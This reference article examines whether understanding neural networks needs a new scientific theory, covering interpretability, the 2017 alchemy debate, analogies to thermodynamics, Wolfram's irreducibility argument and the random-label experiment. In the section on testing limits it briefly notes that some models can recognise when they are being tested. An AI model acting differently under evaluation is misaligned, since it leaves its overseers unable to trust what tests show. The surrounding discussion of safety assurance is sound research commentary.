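# Whether a scientific breakthrough is needed to understand AI systems, and what form it could take

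## What it would mean to understand a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Engineers choose a structure for the network, supply examples, and run a procedure that automatically adjusts the weights until the outputs are mostly right. Chatbots, image generators and programs that predict the shapes of proteins are all made this way. Their builders can describe the training exactly but usually cannot explain how the finished network arrives at an answer. Researchers disagree about what it would take to explain this. Some expect a new idea on the scale of thermodynamics, some think theory will build up gradually, some think the necessary ideas already exist, and others doubt that any short explanation exists.

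### How training works

Four ingredients fix a network and its training, according to Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a survey that doubles as a manifesto. The architecture is a formula f(x; θ) that turns an input x into an output by way of the weights θ. The data are pairs of inputs and desired outputs. The objective, or loss, L(θ), is a single number measuring how wrong the outputs are. The learning rule is usually some form of gradient descent:

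new θ = old θ − η ∇L(old θ)

Here ∇L is the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Training normally starts from random weights.

A network with two weights can illustrate the rule. It has one neuron, a unit that computes a single number from its inputs. The neuron multiplies the input x by a weight w and replaces any negative result with zero, giving h = max(0, wx). The output is vh, where v is the second weight. Suppose the data consist of one example, input 2 with correct output 3, and the loss is the squared error. If the weights start at w = 0.5 and v = 1, then h = 1, the output is 1, and the loss is (1 − 3)² = 4. The gradient is 2(1 − 3)h = −4 for v and 2(1 − 3)vx = −8 for w. Both are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss. With η = 0.05, v rises by 0.2 and w by 0.4.

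| | w | v | Output for input 2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| After one step | 0.90 | 1.20 | 2.16 | 0.71 |
| After two steps | 1.10 | 1.35 | 2.98 | 0.0005 |

A large language model goes through the same loop with billions of weights, and its examples are passages of text in which it has to predict what comes next.

Even in the toy network, the weights do not move independently, because the gradient for w contains v and the gradient for v depends on w. The one training example also does not determine the output for other inputs. For an input of −2, the trained network outputs 0 because its neuron turns negative values into zero, while the straight line y = 1.5x, which fits the same example perfectly, outputs −3. A learning method's inductive bias is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Generalisation,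 which means performing well on examples outside the training data, depends on whether that bias suits the problem.

### Complete access without understanding

Anyone who trains a neural network can record every weight, gradient and intermediate value at every step, then change one thing and train it again. Companies keep the weights of many commercial models private, but their own researchers, who have access to them, have the same difficulty understanding the models as everyone else. Simon and colleagues point out that scientists who study other complex systems often have to infer the governing equations from observation, whereas the experimenter writes the equations that govern a network's training. They attribute the difficulty to complexity. The ingredients of training interact nonlinearly across an enormous number of dimensions, the results depend subtly on settings such as the learning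 rate, and no one has found a simple description of natural images and text, even though anyone with the dataset can inspect every sample.

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) suggest that people understand the code that defines a network because it is compact. Fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The trained network, however, consists of millions of weights, and a person who has all of them still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player needs only three rules to never lose, while nobody has found a similarly short list of rules for Go. For networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, Lillicrap and Kording report that the available compression methods could not readily get below about 100,000 free parameters, and that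 the compressed versions were no easier for a human to read. That figure reflects the methods of 2019, and a shorter description may still be possible.

Biologists have met a similar problem. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, note that a complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* has not been enough to understand the worm. The comparison is imperfect because a network's weights fully specify how its connections behave, while a wiring diagram leaves much of this out. If anything, this makes it more striking that we don't understand networks.

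Simon and colleagues deny that "opacity" is the central problem, meaning that nothing prevents researchers from inspecting a network. Philosophers often use the word differently. On Paul Humphreys's definition, quoted in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, a process is epistemically opaque to someone who does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The two usages are compatible. A network with every weight on file can still be opaque in Humphreys's sense, because its builders do not know which of the billions of numbers matter for a given answer, or why.

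### Three things people mean by understanding

Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, says that computer scientists struggle to understand two separate things: why a system gives a certain output for a given input, and why some models do so well on new data. Understanding the second requires a theory of training that explains why gradient descent finds good solutions at all, and why those solutions generalise when so many others would fit the training data equally well. Simon and colleagues call their version of this theory learning mechanics.

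The first kind of understanding requires an account of the mechanism inside one trained model. Mechanistic interpretability tries to provide this by reverse-engineering the network's computations. One of its better-known results concerns a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, rather than the procedure with carries that people might expect. Researchers recognised the method only in retrospect.

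A regulator or safety engineer may care most about what the model will do in a situation nobody has tested. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. According to the paper, accurate prediction in new scenarios is difficult, and "arguably impossible", without knowledge of the internals. Even if that is right, knowing the mechanisms might be far from enough to predict what the network will do.

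*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) provides the clearest evidence that a theory of training would not settle how a particular model behaves. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, on the same dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the usual test, the copies all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They were then tested on sentences with subject and object swapped, where the correct answer is, for example, that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Even a theory that perfectly predicted the scores on the usual test would not predict how any one copy handles the swapped sentences.

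Evidence that this carries over to other settings is mixed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports a similar effect in tasks that require a model to handle longer inputs than it trained on. Runs that differ only in their random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data) fall into a group that succeeds and a group that fails, so a capability can seem to appear suddenly with size when the seed accounts for much of the difference. By contrast, *PolyPythias* (2025) found that across fifty training runs of language models, benchmark accuracy at a given size was mostly consistent between seeds. The two exceptions were models with 410 million parameters that had spikes in loss during training. Chance seems to affect broad averages less than narrow tests of unusual cases, but safety engineers would often ask about the narrow tests.

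Knowing a mechanism does not explain why training produced it. The Fourier method, for example, fully explains how this network adds, but not why gradient descent arrived at that method. Simon and colleagues observe that interpretability researchers have mostly described what networks learned and have left much of how it forms unexplained. Partial knowledge of a mechanism can also be a poor guide to behaviour. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a sceptical commentary, recounts a 2023 DeepMind project on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. After months of work, the researchers identified a group of components involved in a specific task, but those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sharkey and colleagues add that most mechanistic research covers a single prediction step, while the capabilities people worry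 about often unfold over many steps.

Prediction without explanation is common too. Astronomers using Ptolemy's system predicted the planets' positions well for a thousand years by stacking circles on circles. According to an essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, Newton's theory was hardly more accurate. Its advantage was that one law covered orbits, falling apples and the tides. The contrast is less clean than that, because Kepler's ellipses had already made planetary tables much more accurate by Newton's time. Scaling laws, the empirical formulas that relate a network's loss to its size, data and computation, can be compared to Ptolemy's system in the same way.

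Even when researchers can predict a model's loss, they cannot reliably predict what the model can do. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that performance on specific tasks closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a more encouraging result from Mayilvahanan and colleagues in 2025, who found that loss does correspond to capability across changes of scale and architecture, provided the training data stay fixed. This is progress on forecasting test scores, but it does not show how a model will act in a situation no test covers.

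### What a breakthrough could look like

A breakthrough, for the purpose of this question, is a new concept, law or method that makes a class of previously unpredictable facts about networks predictable, and that existing ideas did not yield by accumulation. An elegant redescription of known results would not qualify, and neither would a well-tuned version of an old technique, however useful. Newton's theory passes because of the apples and the tides more than because of the planets. Something comparable for neural networks could take several forms:

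- A new law, meaning a short formula that connects measurable quantities, as Boyle's law connects the pressure and volume of a gas.
- A new unit of analysis, as atoms were for chemistry. The single neuron was the natural first candidate, but many neurons are polysemantic, responding to several apparently unrelated things. Many researchers now work with features, properties of the input that a network represents internally, although the term has no agreed formal definition.
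- New mathematics. Simon and colleagues list among their open problems a theory that captures the structure of natural data, and a precise notion of the "simplicity" that trained networks seem to favour.
- A new definition of explanation. Without one, two researchers can look at the same analysis of a network and disagree about whether it explains anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose criteria, among them that an explanation must be causal and open to refutation.
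- A new way of doing the research. ICLR's *Scientific Methods for Understanding Deep Learning (Sci4DL)*, a workshop at one of the main machine-learning conferences, promotes hypotheses and controlled experiments as a complement to theorems, which so far apply only to overly simplified settings.

Four positions recur on whether any of this is necessary. Hewitt and colleagues argue that we need new concepts because machines form categories that people have no words for. Simon and colleagues argue that a theory is already emerging and needs time and effort. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that existing concepts are enough to explain the generalisation behaviour that people find most puzzling. Lillicrap and Kording, like AI Frontiers, suspect that there may be no compact theory of a trained network.

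These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they often concern different kinds of understanding. Wilson writes about generalisation and grants that deep learning remains mysterious in other ways. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that anyone can briefly describe the finished network, but maintain that people understand the rules that produce it. Both could be right. Direct disagreements begin when someone proposes a specific theory and makes claims for it.

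Simon and colleagues set seven standards for their own theory: it should be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. It would be unfair to demand some of these of other approaches, such as interpretability, which is still largely qualitative. Four simpler tests apply to any approach.

1. Does the idea predict results in advance? Accounting for known results afterwards is much easier. *Quick Paper Review*, a critical response to Simon and colleagues, complains that research on learning dynamics has mostly done the latter.
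2. Does it hold for large models? Simon and colleagues concede that the objects theorists now understand are primitive next to a large language model. Sharkey and colleagues mention a mathematical proof of how accurate a network must be, which took great effort for a network with a single layer and an artificial task.
3. Does it support any conclusion about a particular model's behaviour? The hundred copies of BERT are the reason to ask this separately. *Quick Paper Review* argues that learning mechanics, even if it succeeds, offers no hope of recovering the algorithm inside a given network.
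4. Does it change what engineers do? A theory could be true and fail this test, but success here is hard to fake. Sharkey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers generally still trained, monitored and debugged modern systems without relying on their inner workings. Simon and colleagues point to rules for carrying settings such as the learning rate from small models to large ones. *Quick Paper Review* accepts these as the notable exception, then adds that engineers could have found them by experiment or from simple toy models.

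## The dispute over whether machine learning is alchemy

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said in a talk at NIPS, one of machine learning's main conferences, that the field had become alchemy. He and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, had won the conference's Test of Time award for an older paper. Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, replied the next day that the comparison was insulting and wrong. People still use many of that week's arguments when they debate whether neural networks need a new theory.

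### What Rahimi and Recht charged

Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy was partly a compliment. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), a news report on the dispute, he credited alchemists with metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines, much as machine-learning researchers could claim credit for programs that beat people at Go. But alchemists also thought they could turn base metals into gold, and scientists later had to dismantle two thousand years of their theories. Rahimi worried that software built by trial and error was already entering healthcare and public debate, and he wanted such systems to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

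Many of the examples concerned gradient descent. Two came from a public list of problems with TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks. Computers round off after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order changes the last digits of the sum. In these cases that small difference, which should not matter, sent training towards a very different solution.

Another example was weaker than it looked. A small change in rounding had ruined a training run, and Rahimi presented this too as a sign of how fragile the method is. Recht (2017), in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, conceded a few days later that the cause was a software bug. The run used Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that keeps a running average v of the squared gradient g² for each weight:

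new v = β₂ × old v + (1 − β₂) × g²

The constant β₂ was meant to be 0.999, but the new rounding turned it into 1, so the average never leaves its starting value of zero. Adam then divides this average, v, by a correction factor of 1 − β₂ᵗ after t steps. That factor is also zero, so the calculation breaks down. The mistake arguably supports the speech's argument, because two experienced researchers took a bug for a property of the method, and they had no theory of how much sensitivity to expect that could have helped them spot the mistake.

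Trial and error can also make a method look better than it is. Practitioners adjust a network's design until gradient descent can train it. A faster training rule may then fit the training data sooner but do worse on new data, because the design was adjusted to suit gradient descent. Recht concluded that gradient descent need not be especially good at learning. The speech also covered batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training. Nobody understood it, and Rahimi had meant to add that it works amazingly well, but forgot to on stage.

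Rahimi and Recht wanted better experiments more than they wanted theorems. They complained that "empirical" had come to mean beating a benchmark or trying things until something worked. They asked researchers to run controlled experiments like those in physics, prove simple theorems, and say "because it worked" only as a last resort, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. Rahimi and other collaborators followed up with a paper in April 2018. According to Hutson's *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, it documented examples of the problem and proposed remedies. One remedy was to delete the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see what each contributes.

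Yarin Gal's *The Science of Deep Learning* (2015) made a similar request two years before the speech and gave a modest example of how theory can help an engineer. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, helps a network generalise. Gal counted at least five attempts to make it work in networks that read a sequence one step at a time, all with limited success. A statistical explanation of why dropout works implied a fix that no one had tried, switching off the same neurons at every step, and preliminary tests seemed to support it.

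### LeCun's reply

In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun agreed that understanding is good but denied that its absence was a scandal. He argued that working devices have almost always come before their theory: the telescope came before optical theory, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, and the computer before computer science. He wrote that criticising engineers for working without a theory was "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz". In his view, theorists left to themselves study simple phenomena, and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance.

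The best evidence in LeCun's reply comes from the field's history. A convex loss function is shaped like a single bowl, so going downhill always leads to the bottom. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so nobody could guarantee that training would reach a good solution. LeCun says researchers therefore abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks already worked well in many situations, and turned to methods with proofs. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you lost them somewhere else.

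That history is a strong argument against refusing to use methods that lack a proof, but Rahimi and Recht had not proposed that. It also supports the case for better theory, from which researchers in those years would have learned that the missing guarantee hardly mattered.

*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post on the exchange, concedes LeCun's point where the goal is practical, but for someone who wants to understand the terrain, it can make sense to start where the light is and work outwards. Two results in Quanta Magazine's *Foundations Built for a General Theory of Neural Networks* give an idea of what theory had established at the time. David Rolnick and Max Tegmark proved that, for certain tasks with 100 input variables, a network with one layer needs 2¹⁰⁰ neurons where a deeper one needs only about 2¹⁰. Jesse Johnson proved that a network whose layers are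 no wider than its number of inputs cannot draw a closed loop around a group of points, however many layers it has. Both results concern what a network could compute with the right weights, and neither establishes whether training will find them.

The tone softened within hours. Rahimi answered that by rigour he meant "simple experiments, simple theorems". LeCun liked the idea but, Synced reports, doubted that simple theorems specific to neural networks exist, for the same reason that there is no general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity or for the flow of a fluid. This objection is more serious than the one about Watt, because it suggests that the theory may never come. But fluid dynamics is a science even though engineers lack a general solution to its equations. The Reynolds number, a single ratio of speed, size, density and viscosity, helps them predict when a smooth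 flow will turn turbulent. A theory of neural networks could be useful in the same way without giving exact solutions.

On LeCun's account, success should also attract theorists, and the survey by Simon and colleagues shows that to some extent it has. But the gap Rahimi complained of has not closed. *Position* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026), a paper at another of the main conferences, describes a field still divided between engineers who chase benchmark scores and theorists whose idealised results often don't apply to modern systems.

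### How far the steam engine analogy goes

Both sides of the dispute cite the steam engine. LeCun uses it to argue that engineers need not wait for theory. Boris Hanin, a mathematician who studies neural networks, uses it in Quanta Magazine to argue that theory is worth having, because engineering alone produced good trains but rockets required thermodynamics.

The dates support LeCun. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, Watt's much better engine was on sale by 1776, and Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824. What Carnot added supports Hanin. In the form that later physicists gave it, Carnot's result is that no engine working between a hot source and a cold sink can turn more than a certain fraction of its heat into work:

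maximum efficiency = 1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

The temperatures are in kelvin, counted from absolute zero. An engine with steam at 100 °C (373 K) and a condenser at 20 °C (293 K) can reach at most 21%, however good its pistons are. Raising the steam to 300 °C raises the limit to 49%. The formula covers every heat engine, including ones that nobody had built, and engineers could see from it that they should raise the steam temperature. It would easily meet this reference's definition of a breakthrough.

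The analogy is less helpful for predicting what will happen with neural networks. Watt did more than tinker. While repairing a model of Newcomen's engine, he measured how much steam it used and found that most of it went into reheating the cylinder, which cooled on each stroke. He devised the separate condenser to fix this. His measurement was a simple experiment of the kind Rahimi and Recht asked for, so his work is a poor counterexample to their argument.

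Carnot's successors also had an advantage because temperature, pressure and volume were already familiar, and people had instruments to measure them. Nobody knows which few combinations of a neural network's numbers could serve the same purpose. Loss is one good candidate, though the hundred copies of BERT show the risk of relying on a single score.

LeCun's list is also selective. Radio preceded information theory, but it came after James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which predicted radio waves. Nuclear reactors and lasers also came out of theory. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, states the opposite rule, that reliable technology typically emerges from theoretical understanding, and treats modern AI as the exception. Both rules have many examples, so neither can settle whether AI needs a theory now. LeCun's list contains only technologies that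 theory eventually explained, so it is a poor guide to whether theory will explain AI.

Thermodynamics also didn't enable anyone to predict when a particular boiler would burst. Boilers kept exploding for decades after Carnot, and inspections, better materials and construction codes did much to stop the explosions. That is a discouraging precedent for anyone who hopes a general theory of training will settle their worries about what a particular AI system will do.

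Cryptography may be a closer match. The streetlight post compares cryptography before Claude Shannon, and before Diffie and Hellman's work in the 1970s, to alchemy. Inventors judged their ciphers safe because nobody they knew could break them, but a bad cipher can pass that test for years. Shannon defined perfect secrecy, under which an intercepted message reveals nothing about the original, and proved that it requires a secret key at least as long as the message. Most ciphers in use fall short of this and rely on unproved assumptions. Still, cryptographers can now state those assumptions, and nobody can do that for a claim that a language model is safe.

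### The case for needing a theory

AI researchers did not foresee their main discoveries. Nguyen points out that results in AI usually come from exploration, and seldom from testing a prediction. Two of the most important findings, that larger networks tend to generalise better and that gradient descent succeeds on a non-convex loss, contradicted the intuitions of the time. Researchers have since proposed explanations for both. At best, this history suggests that a breakthrough is needed. But physicists discovered superconductivity by accident in 1911 and did not explain it until 1957, and nobody called physics alchemy in the meantime. Nguyen thinks "alchemy" suits deep learning better than it suits medicine, where practice is also ahead of theory. Doctors can usually tell whether a problem lies in a molecule, a cell or an organ, but when a network behaves oddly, researchers often do not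 know whether to look at its neurons, layers, training rule or data.

Engineers normally make a new technology safe by letting it fail, finding the cause and trying again. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that this will not work for an AI far more capable than people, because the first serious failure could kill everyone. They conclude that its builders would have to make it safe on the first try, using only what they had learned from weaker systems. According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 11*, the chapter on how AI companies approach this problem is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science".

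Yudkowsky and Soares set a high standard for understanding AI in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, another page of the book's online supplement. Their example of a well-understood system is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Its engineers could state exactly what every number in it meant, whereas interpretability researchers can at best say that a number in a neural network seems related to some concept. The comparison fairly shows how little people know about neural networks. But Deep Blue's engineers still had to run the program to find out what move it would play. They could rely on a weaker guarantee, that any move it played would be legal. Safety probably depends more on a guarantee of that sort than on knowing what every number means.

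The main question is whether engineers can learn enough about large failures from small ones. If more capable systems fail in the same ways as earlier ones, only more severely, then engineers can learn from today's mistakes, and the argument that they need a theory is much weaker. If new abilities bring new kinds of failure, experience with weaker systems could mislead them, and they would need a theory that holds outside the range of past experiments. Even a good theory might not be enough. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American physicists who knew a great deal about nuclear reactions expected a yield of about 6 megatons but got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would stay inert.

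Testing has limits even where nobody expects a catastrophe. If a system passes all of n independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After passing 3,000 tests, it might still fail once in a thousand uses, which would mean a million failures a day for a system that answers a billion questions daily. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure.

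This arithmetic is also too optimistic, because it assumes that the tests are a fair sample of how people will use the system. Nguyen notes that no one can reliably say in advance when an input counts as different from the training data, and cites image classifiers that recognise cows on grass much more readily than cows on a beach. Attackers also search for inputs that make the system fail, and some models can recognise that they are being tested. For these reasons Nguyen thinks that developers might reach very general AI by optimising benchmark scores but could not make it safe that way, because safety depends on a system never doing certain things.

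This argument doesn't make theory a replacement for testing. Any theory of neural networks would have to pass tests too, and mathematical proofs about networks have so far covered small systems or precisely stated requirements. The argument does show that passing tests supports only a narrow claim, and that extending the claim requires a reason to think the untested cases resemble the tested ones. A theory could supply that reason, and so could a good account of the mechanism inside the particular model.

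Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, is the most prominent recent convert to this view. He won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in July 2026. In a TIME opinion piece, *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, Tsimerman (2026) calls mathematics critical to understanding the foundations of a technology in a "precise, reproducible, and rigorous way". Nichols (2026) reported in July, in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*, that Tsimerman was to join OpenAI. In September, Tsimerman announced a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, independent of any company, with its first full research semester in January 2027.

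In Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, Tsimerman says that "we don't have the right ideas yet" for a safe superintelligence, and that mathematicians are used to working in that condition. The institute plans to bring mathematicians up to speed on existing theories and get the most out of them, a more gradual approach than the breakthrough his remark seems to call for. LeCun had also wanted mathematicians involved, and in 2017 he was organising workshops to interest them. Whether mathematicians can help depends partly on whether someone can turn vague questions, such as what a feature is, into exact ones.

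### Whether the field has a paradigm

Researchers often call the study of neural networks "pre-paradigmatic". The term comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). According to Jang's summary in *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, Kuhn denied that science grows by steadily accumulating facts. Scientists work within a paradigm, a shared framework of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. A field that has not yet agreed on a paradigm is pre-paradigmatic. Once it has, researchers do normal science, solving puzzles within the framework. When enough anomalies, or results that resist explanation, build up, the field enters a crisis in which people question its basic assumptions. The crisis may end with a new paradigm.

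Lee Sharkey, who co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, disputes the label for that field. He argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that the field inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and from the early study of neural networks as models of the mind. The inherited ideas include that networks represent things and that a representation can be spread over many neurons. The field's methods also have precedents in neuroscience. Searching for the images that most excite an artificial neuron resembles David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's 1959 work on neurons in living brains, and switching off part of a network resembles making a lesion. In Sharkey's account, the field has already had one crisis, over neurons that respond to unrelated things, and entered a second around 2025, partly because nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature.

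Critics reply that a bad framework is no help. One such essay, *mech interp lacks good paradigms*, recalls a thought experiment in which researchers apply popular interpretability techniques to a microprocessor, which people understand completely, and fail to discover its structure. The essay also imagines someone studying a physical system without the right concepts, who finds a quantity that rises when the system gets warmer and also when two different gases mix, and decides that it must be polysemantic, or have several meanings. The quantity is recognisably entropy, which has a single meaning that the investigator lacks the theory to see. By analogy, neurons and features that seem to mean several things at once may do so only because researchers lack the right concepts.

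Much of this disagreement is about the word "pre-paradigmatic". Sharkey shows that interpretability researchers share a framework, but largely accepts the critics' complaint that it does not work well. Sharkey also grants that the field might count as pre-paradigmatic if seen as a branch of machine learning. When a reader asked whether the question should change what anyone does, Sharkey was unsure.

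The difference matters a little more for the prospects of a breakthrough. A pre-paradigmatic field needs its first good framework, while a field in crisis at least has a list of anomalies that a new idea would have to explain. But Kuhn did not think that every crisis ends in a revolution. Sometimes the old methods turn out to be enough, and sometimes scientists set the problem aside for a later generation. Diaz-Rodriguez cites Kuhn to support the view that major advances often come from chains of small, clear steps instead of isolated breakthroughs.

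### Wolfram's case that no short explanation exists

Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software entrepreneur, thinks neural networks may never get a theory like the one Carnot developed for heat engines. His argument in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) relies on computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if the only way to find out what it does is to run every step. Wolfram has long argued that even very simple programs often behave like this.

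To study learning, Wolfram replaced neural networks with much simpler systems. One was a cellular automaton, a row of coloured cells that all update at the same time according to a table of rules. Wolfram wanted a table with 27 entries that would produce a pattern lasting exactly 40 steps. A program found one by starting from a blank table, changing one entry at a time at random, and discarding changes that took the pattern further from the target. In a later version, each position in a grid could follow one of two rules, and these choices were roughly equivalent to a network's weights. After 50,000 random changes, a grid had learned to approximate a simple mathematical function.

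Different runs found different solutions, and hardly any looked like something an engineer would design. A person could make a pattern last 50 steps in such a grid by putting one instance of the second rule in the right place, but the random search usually missed this simple solution and found something complicated that happened to work. Wolfram concludes that training picks whatever works from an enormous stock of complicated computations. On this view, explaining why a trained network works is like explaining the pattern of a dry-stone wall, which depends on the stones that were lying around. He therefore doesn't expect a general science of machine learning in the traditional sense.

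The experiments support the claim that simple trial and error can produce solutions nobody can read. They are weaker evidence that no readable description exists, because a computation can look disordered until someone finds the right way to view it, as happened with the network that learned modular addition. Wolfram's tasks are also fairly arbitrary. Lasting exactly 40 steps doesn't require an orderly solution, whereas language and images are full of regularities that a network could exploit. Gradient descent might also favour different solutions from a search that makes random changes.

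Wolfram allows one large exception, which is that irreducible systems always contain what he calls pockets of reducibility, where simple laws hold, as they do for the pressure of a gas. Researchers have already found some such pockets in neural networks. Loss falls along smooth curves as networks grow, and theory can predict how the best learning rate changes with network size. These are general laws about training, so the prediction that there will be no general science looks too strong. Wolfram still doubts whether researchers can learn anything about how a network processes information from regularities in aggregate quantities, and so far they have learned very little about it from these laws.

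*Aren't AIs "just math"?*, also from the online supplement, argues that knowledge of how AIs work may still be possible even though "we don't have it yet". If Wolfram is right about individual networks, it becomes much harder to meet Yudkowsky and Soares's demand that people understand AI before anyone builds a superhuman one. In Wolfram's view, anyone who wants to guarantee in advance what a system will do has to keep it reducible, and so give up some of its power.

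## The random-label experiment and whether old theory can explain it

Statistical learning theory offers a way to guarantee something about a trained model without examining its internals. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis laid its foundations around 1970, and for decades it was the standard account of when a program that does well on its training data will also do well on new data. In 2016 an experiment with image classifiers showed that this account fails for neural networks. Many researchers concluded that they needed a new theory of generalisation, but Wilson thinks a different part of statistical learning theory is enough.

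### What classical theory promised

A model's training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong. Its true error is the chance that it gets a new example from the same source wrong. A model generalises well when the gap between the two is small. If someone picks a model before seeing any data, its training error estimates its true error in the way that a poll estimates public opinion. With n examples, the chance that the training error understates the true error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²).

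Training breaks this reasoning, because it picks the model after looking at the data. If a million people each guess the results of twenty coin tosses, one of them will probably get all twenty right, but that person has no gift for prediction. To allow for this kind of luck, theorists multiply the chance of a misleading result by the number of candidate models, M. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate then satisfies

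true error ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The more models training could have chosen from, the less a good fit proves. A neural network has infinitely many possible weight settings, so the count M is infinite. Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced M with a measure of capacity, the largest number of examples that a class of models can label in every possible way. Straight lines can split some sets of three points in a plane in every way, but no set of four, so their capacity is three. Capacity usually grows with the number of parameters, but the sine curves y = sin(ax) have one parameter and infinite capacity.

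The rule of thumb that practitioners took from this was to choose a class of models with intermediate capacity, since one that is too simple misses real patterns and one that is too flexible fits noise. A graph of test error against capacity should therefore be U-shaped. Anyone who needed a flexible model was supposed to add regularisation, typically a penalty that favours simpler models even if they fit the training data less closely. Wilson quotes a well-known textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

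### Networks that memorise random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10, a collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They then trained the same networks on a copy in which every label was random, so a frog might be labelled a truck. Because the labels had no relation to the images, they expected training to stall or slow down badly, but the networks memorised the random labels with the same settings and only somewhat more time. Ben Recht, a co-author, gave the alchemy speech with Rahimi a year later.

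| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.6 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.4 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.7 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1.2 million | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

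In these runs, which used no regularisation, all four networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels, but their test accuracy ranged from 50% to 86%. We can therefore infer very little from a perfect fit to the training data about how well a network generalises.

On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training photographs and 1,000 classes, a larger network memorised 95.2% of the random labels. Networks also fitted labels to images made of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the network fitted all the labels, and its test error rose steadily with the share that were random. It had evidently learned the pattern in the correct labels while memorising the random ones.

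This makes capacity bounds empty, as the Inception network shows. A capacity bound is one number that limits the gap for every weight setting and every source of data. With one weight setting, the network memorised the random labels, with a training error of zero and a true error of about 90%. A valid bound for 50,000 examples must therefore allow a gap of at least 90 percentage points. The same bound applies to the network trained on true labels, whose actual gap was 14 points. For that network, it guarantees only a true error of no more than about 90%, which guessing would achieve, so researchers call it vacuous.

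The weight settings that gradient descent can reach don't form a simple enough class to save the classical account, because they include those of the network that memorised the random labels. Regularisation doesn't save it either. Turning off all regularisation lowered Inception's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 89% to 86%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 18 points, but the network still got 59.8% right, where guessing would get 0.1%. With two kinds of regularisation turned on, the ImageNet network could still memorise 91% of random labels.

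Other classical bounds rely on stability, meaning how little replacing one training example changes the trained model. Zhang and colleagues point out that the usual version, uniform stability, does not depend on the labels, so it cannot distinguish the network that learned from the one that memorised. They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For their version of CIFAR-10, that is about 102,000 weights, and the smallest network in the table has almost twelve times as many.

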